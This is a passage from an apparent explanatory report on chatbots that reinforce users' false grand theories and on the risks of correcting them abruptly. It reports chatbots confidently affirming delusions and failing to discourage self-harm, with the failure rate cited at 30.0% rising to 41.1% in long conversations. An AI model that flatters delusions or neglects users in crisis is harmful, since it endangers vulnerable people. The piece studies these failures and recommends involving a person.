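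Someone who has just given up a grand theory is likely to be unsure what to believe. If they simply accept the chatbot's new answer, they lose the false belief, but the chatbot's next confident mistake could give them a new one. This is a further reason to have users check the evidence themselves, since doing so gives them independent feedback on the chatbot.

Finally, a correction can cause distress even when it is accurate and kind. Nicholls and colleagues warn that someone may experience a chatbot's sudden reversal as abandonment or gaslighting, and may keep the belief while losing the companion that helped build it. Some might switch to another chatbot that agrees with them. Others will accept the correction and feel ashamed, as Brooks did before he became suicidal.

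In *DelusionEval*, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases after a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Adding 350 earlier messages raised that rate to 41.1%. The chatbot may therefore be least reliable in a crisis during the long conversations that most need correction. A system should have a way to bring in a person before it begins such a correction.
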